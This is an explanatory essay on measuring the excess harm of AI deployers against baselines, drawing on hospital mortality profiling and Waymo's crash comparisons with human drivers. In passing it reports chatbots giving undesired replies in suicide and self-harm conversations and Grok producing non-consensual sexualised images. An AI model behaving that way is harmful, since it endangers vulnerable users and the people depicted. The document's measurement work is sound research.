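# Measuring the Excess Harm of an AI Deployer Against a Baseline When Incidents Are Rare

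## What excess harm means and how hospitals came to be compared

Excess harm is the number of harmful events that occur in the use of a product or service, minus the number that would have occurred without it, or with some stated alternative in its place. Health officials have tried to measure something like it in hospitals for about forty years, by comparing each hospital's deaths with the deaths they would expect among the same patients. Regulators of artificial intelligence now face a similar question about deployers, the organisations that put an AI system into use with the public or in their own work. A deployer may or may not have built the underlying model. (The EU's AI Act draws the line in much the same place. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which applies the Act's terms to reported incidents, assigns the role to whoever used the system "under its authority" when the harm came about.)

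Chatbots account for much of the current interest. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), from a Virginia state commission, counts around 100 chatbot bills in US legislatures this year, 16 of them signed into law. It also cites a Pew survey that found 64% of American teenagers use chatbots. The harms that prompted the bills include suicides and delusional spirals. These harms also happen to people who have never used a chatbot, so a regulator has to ask whether a given deployer causes more harm than would otherwise have occurred.

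Deployer A and Deployer B are invented chatbot companies. In one year A has 5 incidents and B has 100, but B has 400,000 user-years of use, forty times A's 10,000 (one user-year is one person using the service for one year). Per 10,000 user-years, A has 5 incidents and B has 2.5. A's rate is higher because minors make up 60% of its use and only 20% of B's, and in this example minors come to harm at six times the adult rate. Given its amount of use and share of minors, each company has two and a half times as many incidents as expected.

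### The arithmetic

An incident is a harmful event that meets a fixed written definition, so that two people counting from the same records get the same number. Exposure is the number of opportunities for an incident, such as miles driven, conversations or user-years. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure. The baseline is the rate we would expect without the system, or with a stated alternative in its place.

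Suppose the baseline for A and B is 3 incidents per 10,000 user-years among minors and 0.5 among adults. The expected count for each is its user-years among minors times the minors' rate, plus its user-years among adults times the adults' rate.

| Invented example | Deployer A | Deployer B |
|---|---|---|
| User-years, minors | 6,000 | 80,000 |
| User-years, adults | 4,000 | 320,000 |
| Expected incidents, minors | 1.8 | 24 |
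| Expected incidents, adults | 0.2 | 16 |
| Expected incidents, total | 2 | 40 |
| Observed incidents | 5 | 100 |
| O/E ratio | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Excess harm | 3 | 60 |

Statisticians use the term "risk adjustment" for calculating the expected number of incidents from the characteristics of the people and uses a deployer serves. The O/E ratio is observed incidents divided by expected incidents. Excess harm is observed incidents minus expected incidents.

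The ratio and the difference can lead a regulator to different priorities. A and B have the same ratio, but B accounts for twenty times as much total excess harm, so an inspector with time for one visit would probably go to B. Per user-year, A's excess is larger, at 3 per 10,000 compared with 1.5 for B, because the ratio is the same and A's users started from a higher baseline.

Excess harm can also be negative. A system that replaces something more dangerous may have incidents of its own and still leave people better off, so Mengesha and colleagues want a full analysis to subtract the harm the system prevents. An excess doesn't establish who or what is to blame, because it is calculated by subtracting a baseline, and a bad baseline can produce an excess even if the product is not at fault.

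### How far a count moves by chance

Even if the baseline is exactly right and Deployer A is no worse than it, A won't have two incidents every year. Some years it will have none, and in an unlucky year it will have five.

The usual model for this is the Poisson distribution. Cut a year's exposure into a great many small pieces, each with the same tiny chance of an incident, and let no incident make another more or less likely. If the expected total is μ, the probability of exactly k incidents is

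P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The chances don't in fact have to be equal across pieces so long as each is small, which is convenient, since minors and adults differ. The variance of the count equals μ, so its standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) is the square root of μ.

With μ = 2, the formula gives a 14% chance of no incidents, 27% each for one and two, 18% for three, 9% for four, and about 5% for five or more. So a regulator watching a hundred companies like A, none worse than the baseline, should expect about five of them to have at least as many incidents as A. For B, μ is 40 and the standard deviation is about 6.3, so 100 incidents is more than nine standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of a count that high is below one in a hundred trillion. A's ratio of 2.5 could easily be bad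 luck, but B's identical ratio must have another explanation, which could still be a wrong baseline.

Real hospitals show the same thing. Normand and Shahian (2007), in *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling*, tabulate deaths within 30 days of heart bypass surgery at 13 Massachusetts hospitals in 2002. Overall 2.19% of patients died. Two of the hospitals had no deaths at all, which sounds excellent until one sees that they had operated on 26 and 80 patients. At the state's average death rate, a hospital with 26 cases has a 56% chance of a perfect record, and one with 80 cases has a 17% chance. (Those figures treat each patient as a separate yes-or-no event. The Poisson formula gives 57% and 17%, so for rare events it hardly matters which one uses.)

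At the other end of the table, Hospital 3 had 15 deaths among 381 patients, where the state average implies about 8.3. By the Poisson formula, the chance of 15 or more deaths would then be about 2%. But the state average doesn't account for how sick a hospital's patients are, and Hospital 3's were sicker than most. Adjusting for their condition raises the expected death rate to 2.94%, or about 11.2 deaths, and the chance of 15 or more to about 16%.

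The Poisson model assumes that incidents arrive independently. If one faulty software update harms thirty users in a weekend, the count will vary more from year to year than the model predicts, and a regulator relying on the model will treat a single piece of bad luck or negligence as thirty separate incidents and see excess harm.

### The counterfactual hospital

Profiling means comparing providers' outcomes with those expected for the people they served. The clearest account of what such a comparison means is *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), written by a committee of statisticians who reviewed the methods of Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older people. It defines the question as how a hospital's mortality for a condition compares with what a national model predicts for the kinds of patients that hospital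 treats.

Few hospitals treat the same mix of patients, so the committee described a hypothetical comparator, a "counterfactual hospital" that has the real hospital's patients and performs at the national norm. A statistical model fitted to patients across the country uses what doctors knew at admission to estimate each patient's probability of death. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of deaths. Observed deaths divided by expected deaths give the standardised mortality ratio, the term hospitals use for the O/E ratio. A value of 1.0 means typical performance for those patients.

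Ash and colleagues illustrate this with two hospitals. One sees mostly low-risk patients and has an expected death rate of 6%. The other is a referral centre for extremely sick patients and has an expected rate of 16%. If each treats 1,000 patients and performs exactly as expected, the first has 60 deaths, the second has 160, and both score 1.0. That is the right result for a regulator, since neither hospital is doing worse than the norm for its patients.

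A hospital's ratio does not help a patient decide where to go, because it averages over everyone the hospital treats. A hospital with a good ratio may do worse by a particular kind of patient than a hospital with a poor one. The committee therefore treated advising patients as a separate purpose, which requires a model that also includes the hospital's own features and how they interact with the patient's. Medicare told readers not to use these figures to compare hospitals, and the committee thought it unfortunate that the website publishing them was called Hospital Compare.

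The invented deployers have the same problem. Suppose 2 of A's 5 incidents involve minors and 3 involve adults, while 84 of B's 100 involve minors and 16 involve adults. Among minors, A has about as many incidents as the baseline predicts (2 against 1.8), while B has three and a half times as many (84 against 24). Among adults, B matches the baseline, while A has 3 incidents where the baseline predicts 0.2. The overall ratio is 2.5 for both deployers, so it doesn't show these differences. A parent would want to know about them, even though 3 incidents are too few to learn much from.

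The committee also asked that a profile not adjust for things like a special cardiac care unit. If the unit saves lives, the hospital that built it should get the credit, so the unit must not enter the expected count. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company's expected count would leave out its crisis-line prompts. Because some hospitals treat few patients, the committee advised steadying their ratios by shrinkage, which pulls an unstable estimate toward a group average.

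### From Nightingale to the report card

Florence Nightingale compared death rates among London hospitals in the nineteenth century and, as Normand and Shahian recount, recognized that such comparisons had to account for patients' condition on admission. She also noticed that some hospitals discharged dying patients so that their deaths would be counted at another institution. Ernest Codman, a Boston surgeon, opened his own hospital in 1911, kept meticulous records of how his patients fared and pressed other hospitals to publish theirs. His colleagues did not welcome this, and he eventually resigned from the staff of Massachusetts General Hospital.

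Routine public comparison began in 1986, when the Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), the agency that then ran Medicare, released its first hospital death figures. A second and better set followed in December 1987. According to GAO's *Medicare* (1988), a review by Congress's auditors, the 1987 set covered 5,971 hospitals and listed each one's number of Medicare patients, the percentage who died and the range normally expected for such patients. About 4% of hospitals fell outside their range. HCFA warned that its data could not fully capture how sick patients were, and that the gap between observed and expected deaths did not directly measure quality.

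The warning had little effect on newspaper coverage. *A Survey of Newspaper Coverage of HCFA Hospital Mortality Data* (Rudd and Glanz, 1991) covers 68 articles on the 1987 release. It reports that 94.5% of hospitals were within the expected range, yet 41% of the headlines were negative and 16% positive. More than 2,700 hospitals had sent HCFA comments before publication. In the articles, hospitals with high death rates mostly blamed HCFA's study or said that their patients were sicker. The complaint about sicker patients had some merit. Normand and Shahian mention high mortality rates attributed to a hospice among the anomalies in HCFA's first release, in 1986.

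Chance also affected the results. When the next year's figures came out, the Los Angeles Times, in *Report Points Out Hospital Death Rates*, looked at three groups of diagnoses in California and found that most hospitals outside their predicted range in 1986 were back inside it in 1987. Bad hospitals may sometimes improve that fast, but the same pattern would appear if many of them had only been unlucky. By then HCFA had begun to report several years of figures for each hospital instead of one. According to *Public Reporting of Provider Quality Data* (Dehmer and colleagues, 2014), the agency suspended the releases in 1994, and Medicare did not return to public reporting until 2005, with Hospital Compare.

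Heart surgeons, meanwhile, had a common operation with an unmistakable bad outcome, and after 1986 their professional society built its own clinical database, with far more detail about patients than insurance claims contain. In New York, raw death rates after open-heart surgery in early 1989 ranged from 2.2% at one hospital to 14.3% at another. The state released risk-adjusted results in 1990, at first with numbers in place of the hospitals' names. The names came out the next day and, according to Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, figures for individual surgeons followed after a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Other states copied the scheme, and Britain now publishes death rates for named surgeons (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026, *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*). These report cards became the model for profiling elsewhere in medicine, though they also gave surgeons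 a reason to turn away the sickest patients.

### Where the analogy with AI holds and where it fails

AI deployers, like hospitals, differ in whom they serve. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports lower use among British adults, at two thirds, and Mengesha and colleagues note that companion-character apps are especially popular with teenagers. A deployer with a bad ratio can therefore argue, as hospitals did about their patients in 1987, that its users were more vulnerable to begin with, and sometimes this will be true. The reputational stakes are at least as high as they were for hospitals, with wrongful-death suits already in the courts.

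Countable events are also scarce. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor of AI incidents for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm. After removing duplicates and composite stories, they had one case for 2024 and three for 2025. Heart bypass became the main example of hospital profiling partly because surgeons perform it often enough for statistical comparison. Even so, the 13 Massachusetts hospitals had only 101 deaths in total.

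Other parts of the hospital method transfer badly to chatbots. HCFA could calculate its norm from nearly 6,000 hospitals, none of which had much influence on the average. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had around 80% of chatbot users at the start of 2024 and around 60% by the end of 2025. In an industry this concentrated, the norm largely reflects the leading firm's own record. If a firm with 60% of the exposure has twice the incident rate of everyone else, the industry average is 1.6 times the others' rate, and the firm's O/E ratio against that average is only 1.25.

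The product also changes while the regulator is counting incidents. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's published figures that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired replies in about 60% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm until July 2025, about 20% in August and September, and about 8% from October. A single ratio for 2025 would average over three different products. Hospital comparisons deal with small numbers by pooling several years of data, but that would make this problem worse, because most of the pooled incidents might come from versions that are no longer available.

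Calculating a rate of harm also requires a denominator. A hospital knows how many patients it admitted, and so does Medicare, because it pays the bills. For most AI systems, outsiders don't know how many people use them or for what. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, cautions that none of its counts can be used to estimate incidence or a vendor's risk. The counts depend on who publishes failures, so a vendor with a mature disclosure programme looks worse than one that discloses little.

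The hardest difference to handle may be that many deployers run the same model. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists how to count harm from one model spread across many separate deployments as an unresolved problem. Shared models also make profiling harder. If ten companies build on one flawed model and a regulator compares each with the average of the ten, the baseline includes the harm from the flaw, and all ten can score close to 1.0. Medicare's comparisons would likewise miss a defective heart valve sold to every hospital in the country.

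## Choosing the baseline

Deployers A and B, the two invented chatbot companies, each have 2.5 times as many incidents as expected, but what that ratio means depends on where the reference rates came from. A regulator can choose from at least five baselines, including the rates among people who use no chatbot and the rates among people who use a rival's.

| Baseline | Question a regulator can answer with it |
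|---|---|
| No AI at all | Are people worse off than if the system did not exist? |
| The human or older service that the system displaces | Is it more dangerous than what people would otherwise use? |
| The average of other deployers | Does this company do worse than its competitors with similar users? |
| The deployer's previous version | Did the latest change make things worse? |
| A standard of good practice | Does harm occur that a careful company would have avoided? |

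Hospital regulators compare each hospital with the average of other hospitals, not with leaving patients untreated. For AI deployers, a peer average can hide most of the harm. If the reference rates in the example are the no-AI rates, 2 of A's users and 40 of B's would have come to harm anyway. If both companies double those rates, A has 4 incidents and B has 80, for a total of 84 where 42 would have occurred without AI. The industry average is then twice the no-AI rate, so the expected counts under a peer baseline are also 4 and 80. Both companies score 1.0, which means no excess harm, despite 42 extra incidents. They would also score 1.0 with the original counts of 5 and 100. A peer average will still identify a company that does worse than the rest, which helps an inspector decide whom to visit, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the product should be on the market.

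The previous version is a good baseline for judging an update, since most users are the same, but it favours a company that started badly. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's rate of undesired replies fell from 20% in the previous version to 8% in October 2025, a ratio of 0.4. That ratio would be the same even if a trained counsellor gave undesired replies only 1% of the time.

One possible baseline is the service the AI replaces. For a driverless taxi, that is clearly a human driver. But a teenager who talks to a chatbot late at night might otherwise have phoned a crisis line, searched the web, woken a friend or gone to sleep, and the expected number of incidents depends on how often each of these would have happened. Another possible baseline is a standard of good practice, which comes closest to what a court considers in a negligence case. Nobody has incident counts for an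 ideally careful chatbot company, though, so an evaluator would have to estimate them.

### Net harm

Net harm is the number of incidents a system causes minus the number it prevents. Against a no-AI baseline, excess harm equals net harm, because each incident the system causes adds one to the observed count and each one it prevents subtracts one.

A regulator who sees only the incident counts can't tell how many incidents the chatbot caused and how many it prevented. Suppose B had 35 incidents instead of 100, against 40 expected without AI. Its net harm would be −5. The chatbot may have prevented 5 incidents and caused none. Or it may have prevented all 40 and caused 35 new ones, in which case all 35 families could truthfully say that the chatbot caused their loss.

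The no-AI rate is also the hardest to observe, and it gets harder as use spreads. Suppose chatbots double a teenager's risk, and a regulator uses the incident rate among all teenagers as a stand-in for the no-AI rate. If 10% of teenagers use chatbots, the general rate is 1.1 times the no-AI rate, and users have an O/E ratio of 1.8. At 64%, the share Pew found in the United States, the users' ratio drops to 1.2. At 95% it is 1.03, so the regulator would see almost none of the increase in risk.

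Comparing users with non-users avoids this dilution, but once nearly every teenager has a chatbot, the few who don't are probably unusual in other ways. Rates from before chatbots existed avoid both problems, but they go out of date. A baseline for driverless cars is still relatively easy to find, because people do almost all of the driving in the cities where the cars operate.

### Waymo and the human driver

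Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes the fullest comparison of any AI system with the humans it replaces. The company does the analysis itself, taking data on its own crashes from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. It posts the data so that others can recalculate the figures.

Crash data for Waymo and for human drivers don't cover the same events. For years Waymo had to report almost any contact, and in 41% of its reported crashes with other vehicles or fixed objects, the collision changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Few human drivers would call the police about those. So Waymo compares crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag went off, and crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. For the last group, it requests the police report and counts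 the crash if an officer recorded an incapacitating or fatal injury.

The human rates come from state police records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. *Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis*, a Waymo paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, derived the original set. The rates count crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes. A crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, and a fleet operator counts each of its own cars that crashes, so a human benchmark in crashes per mile would be too low by almost half. Nationally in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

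It is easy to choose a baseline that doesn't match the deployer's data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. It cautions that the incidents include near misses and come from several jurisdictions, while the autonomous miles come only from California. The human figure also appears to count crashes, which would be the wrong unit for a fleet.

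Police records also miss many crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the recorded human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes to March 2026 would shrink from 82% to about 73%. Waymo acknowledges that it can't easily put a confidence interval on the estimate and that under-reporting may differ between cities. It makes no correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage slightly.

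Next comes an adjustment for where the cars drive. Waymo divides each city into small areas and computes

benchmark = Σ wᵢ × rᵢ

where rᵢ is the human crash rate in area i and wᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3. A fleet that does three quarters of its driving downtown gets a benchmark of 5.

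The release to March 2026 covered 220.6 million miles without a human driver. A newer one, to June 2026, covers 271.3 million.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo, to March | Benchmark | Fewer crashes | Waymo, to June | Benchmark | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.23 | 47 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 55 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 305 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 357 |
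| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 707 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 841 |

The serious-injury result is based on very few crashes. Waymo's published percentages and differences imply 3 such crashes by March, compared with about 50 predicted by the benchmark, and still 3 by June, compared with 58. The O/E ratio to June is therefore 0.05, and the excess harm is −55 crashes.

Waymo uses exact confidence intervals, which come directly from the Poisson formula and so remain valid for counts this small. The upper limit is the mean at which the chance of 3 or fewer crashes is 2.5%, and the lower limit is the mean at which the chance of 3 or more is 2.5%. For 3 crashes, the limits are 0.6 and 8.8. Compared with 58 expected crashes, that is a reduction of 85% to 99%, though this range doesn't account for errors in the benchmark.

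Some of the city results are weak evidence because so few crashes were expected. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where it had none, but at the benchmark rate only about 1.9 would be expected over the 8.6 million miles it drove there. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately because it hasn't driven enough miles for a meaningful test.

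The benchmark also changed between the two releases. For serious injuries, it fell from 0.23 to 0.21 overall and from 0.44 to 0.39 in San Francisco. Human drivers are unlikely to have improved that much in three months. A more plausible explanation is that Waymo's driving spread into quieter areas, which changed the benchmark's weights.

### What outsiders found

Researchers from Waymo, its then rival Cruise, the reinsurer Swiss Re, several universities and the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) met in January 2024 to agree on how to do such comparisons. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) presents the resulting Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation checklist. It calls for matching the two sides' reporting rules and for quoting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. The same gain in miles per crash can mean different reductions in the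 crash rate. For example, a gain of 250,000 miles per crash cuts the rate by half against a benchmark of 250,000, but by only 25% against a benchmark of 750,000. Waymo designs its studies to follow the checklist, which its own staff helped to write.

The main independent test came from IIHS in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for under-reporting by leaving the human figures unchanged and removing from the robot figures any crash that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police. They read every narrative that companies had filed from mid-2021 to the end of 2024. After removing duplicates and incidents that didn't qualify, they had 736 incidents left and judged 22% of them reportable or possibly reportable.

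We could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its mileage. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, against 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate was 68% lower (interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Cyclist crashes were the only type with a higher rate than for human drivers, based on 3 crashes. This is consistent with the company's own breakdown in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, 2025), which found no crash type in which Waymo did significantly worse than people.

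The advantage was much smaller in San Francisco, at 35%, and the baseline seems to be the main reason. Teoh and colleagues used human crashes across the whole urban area, including Oakland, and got 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco to March 2026 is 7.25. Even without the correction for unreported crashes, it would be about 4.9, nearly four times the IIHS figure. The periods differ, but most of the gap probably arises because Waymo weights its benchmark toward the dense streets where its cars mostly drive. Waymo's own injury-crash rate in the city, 0.70, is 90% below its benchmark and 45% below the IIHS figure. The weighted benchmark seems fairer, since a car that drives downtown should be compared with human drivers there, but either percentage alone would not show how much the result depends on which streets the baseline reflects.

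All these studies leave out operators that keep their mileage private. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) included them by comparing the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate. Jang used a language model to sort the crash narratives into federal categories, then compared 576 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Because the reporting rules differ, Jang repeated each comparison under several definitions of a reportable crash and kept only the differences that held under all of them.

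Two differences survived. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. The single-vehicle result is firmer because the federal data can't be used to check independently how accurately the model identified turning crashes. In rear-end collisions, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into them. Among human drivers, the two numbers are equal by construction. The result was similar but much less certain when Waymo was excluded.

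That pattern would be misleading if driverless cars provoked rear-end crashes by braking abruptly. Jang saw no sign of this in how often the cars were stationary at impact. However, the operators write the narratives, and the model's output tended to follow their framing. Of the 26 crashes in which the recorded contact points showed the driverless car striking, the model identified 7. Jang therefore took the rear-end result from the contact points. A comparison of crash types also can't establish whether a fleet is safe, because a company that doubled its rate of every kind of crash would still have the same mix.

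### Tougher benchmarks

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, drowsy or texting. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human-driver safety bar "way too low" in the headline of its report on the IIHS study. David Harkey, the institute's president, made the point more mildly in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), where he restricted the finding to "a limited scale" and mentioned that human drivers can be impaired or inattentive. Teoh and colleagues regard the average driver and the capable driver as equally legitimate comparisons.

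Waymo argues that the average driver is the right baseline for measuring its effect on today's roads. In simulations, it also compares its system with an unimpaired driver who is looking at the hazard. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive.

To match Waymo's record to June 2026, attentive drivers would need to have 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver and 95% fewer serious ones. That seems a lot to expect from sobriety and attention, particularly because careless drivers still hit careful ones. They hit Waymo's cars too. Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes, and in that category it is only 48% below the benchmark.

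Newer cars are another demanding baseline because they have automatic braking and similar aids. Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo's cars with human drivers using insurance claims, which don't depend on anyone calling the police. Their first study, over 3.8 million miles, found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers and no injury claims. The second covered 25.3 million miles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest generation of cars.

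The newer cars had perhaps 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average, and using them as the baseline barely reduces Waymo's lead. These were liability claims, which people make against a driver they hold responsible. They therefore measure something closer to blame than police counts do, and a car that other people tend to run into looks better when measured this way.

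Some refinements make the test easier. Waymo's standard benchmark adjusts for where its cars drive but not when, and they do more of their driving late at night than people do. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues estimated in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, another company study, that human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and hours would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as drivers in general. Against that benchmark, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes and 90% fewer serious ones over 127 million miles. The adjusted benchmark more closely matches the driving that Waymo replaces. But if much of the extra risk at night comes from drunk drivers, the adjustment also moves the benchmark further from good practice.

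For a taxi company, the most natural comparison might be with other taxis. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) attempted this in San Francisco with data on human Uber drivers. The driverless mileage was small, about 1 million miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise, and Cruise had the higher crash rate. Waymo says it doesn't use such a benchmark today because no public source gives both crashes and mileage for ride-hail drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

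### From crash rates to net harm

Waymo (2026) infers from its 841 fewer injury crashes that "at least 841 people" avoided injuries they would otherwise have sustained. This is a claim about net harm, which a crash rate alone can't support. About 330 of the 841 come from the correction for unreported crashes. The rest of the calculation assumes that, without Waymo's cars, people would have driven the same 271 million miles.

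They probably wouldn't have. In California, nearly half of the miles that Waymo now drives carry no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Suppose that half of all Waymo's miles were empty and that each mile with a passenger replaced one mile of human driving. The expected number of injury crashes would then be about 512 instead of 1,024, and Waymo's 183 would be about 330 fewer, not 841. (Human ride-hail drivers also drive around between fares, so the figure should be higher for passengers who would otherwise have called an Uber.)

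Whether Waymo's service causes a net increase in crashes depends on how much human driving it replaces. Waymo argues that total traffic would have to grow by more than 80% before a net increase could occur, but this is the wrong test because it doesn't account for that replacement. With an injury-crash rate at 18% of the human rate, the service leaves the number of injury crashes unchanged if 18% of its miles replace human-driven miles. If all of its passengers would otherwise have walked or stayed at home, any driving it did would add crashes.

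Empty cars affect the injury figures in another way, since nobody inside can get hurt. Jang found that 28% of driverless crashes involved an injury, against 66% of human ones, but the driverless share rose to 44% when someone was in the car. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its rate of airbag crashes is also 82% below the benchmark. This is a good answer on crash rates, but it doesn't show how many of the trips, or of the empty miles between them, would have happened without Waymo.

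## Counting incidents and exposure

Outsiders can check Waymo's record because the company has to report its crashes and chooses to publish its mileage. For most AI deployers they have neither, and make do with a count of known incidents from news stories and lawsuits. That count depends on three things at once:

reported incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents reported

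If reports of harm from a chatbot double in a year, the chatbot may have become twice as dangerous, it may have twice as many users, or twice as many families may have spoken to a journalist. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) says that the lack of exposure data is the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance, and that driverless cars are the one kind of AI that largely avoids it. Hiring is a more typical case. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes, because neither employers nor vendors have to disclose the number.

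### Looking harder for incidents

A deployer partly controls what share of its incidents is reported. Suppose Deployer B and a competitor each have 100 equally harmful incidents, with the same kinds of users and the same amount of use. B scans conversations for signs of crisis, follows up complaints and finds 80 of its incidents. The competitor relies on letters from lawyers and finds 20. With 40 incidents expected at each company, B scores 2.0 and the competitor scores 0.5, so the competitor appears safer than the baseline.

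Hospital statisticians call this surveillance bias, and blood clots after surgery are a standard example. Many clots cause no symptoms but show up on an ultrasound scan. Suppose that at each of two hospitals, 5% of surgical patients develop a clot and one clot in five causes symptoms. If one hospital scans every surgical patient and the other scans only those with symptoms, the first reports a clot rate of 5% and the second 1%. The first looks five times worse, although its patients are probably better off because doctors can treat the clots they find. Deaths are much harder to miss, so they are a better measure for comparing hospitals.

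The baseline also has a reporting share. If the deployer and the source of the baseline both catch half of all incidents, the two errors cancel and the O/E ratio is correct. Waymo corrects for unreported human crashes to try to make these errors cancel. The ratio is wrong when one side looks harder for incidents and so catches a larger share of them.

Companies also have legal reasons not to look for incidents. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that a company's written record of harms can be used as evidence against it. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar suits pending. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to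 the company's liability. That might well make products safer, but regulators would have no incident records to count.

Automated monitoring doesn't remove the need for people to report incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were service failures, and the share could be quite different for self-harm, which often happens after the user has closed the app.

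A regulator with several sources can sometimes estimate how many incidents it is missing. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator. The regulator's database draws on at least ten systems besides the main one.

One common method estimates the total number of incidents by comparing two lists. Suppose hospital records contain 40 of B's incidents, user complaints contain 50, and 20 incidents appear on both lists. The complaints include half of the hospital cases, so if they also include half of all incidents, the total is 100. This works only if appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Lawsuits and newspaper stories would be a poor pair because journalists find stories by reading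 lawsuits, which would make the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

### What the news picks up

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor rely mainly on news reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* checks how well such a database tracks real events in California, where companies testing driverless cars must report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year.

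*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* takes 75 driverless-car incidents from the AI Incident Database and assigns each month to one of six phases, which range from no known occurrence through rapid expansion to rare and under control. It then does the same with the state's collision filings. From 2019 to early 2025, the two sets of phases agreed in 15.3% of months, where chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

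κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The database had no incidents in 54% of the months compared, while the state received at least one collision report in every month. Slow news coverage doesn't explain the mismatch, because the correlation between the two series was only 0.2 even after allowing for the delay that best aligned them.

The test is slightly unfair to the database, which includes some incidents outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision. The state filings are also raw counts here, so they too reflect both risk and mileage. Dividing the database's incidents by miles driven turned a flat count into a falling rate, but a trend that strong would occur by chance about 27% of the time. Still, a regulator with only the news reports could hardly have told when collisions were rising or falling.

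Even with complete reporting, someone has to decide what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harms in those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

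*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. A regulator could log these images as one incident or as millions. Either counting rule can work for an O/E ratio, as long as the baseline uses the same rule.

### Choosing a unit of exposure

Even in medicine, which keeps better records than most fields, Santoro describes three plausible units of exposure for AI: an output, meaning any score or prediction the software generates; an assisted decision, in which the software makes a recommendation and a clinician responds; and, most broadly, a patient encounter during which any AI was active.

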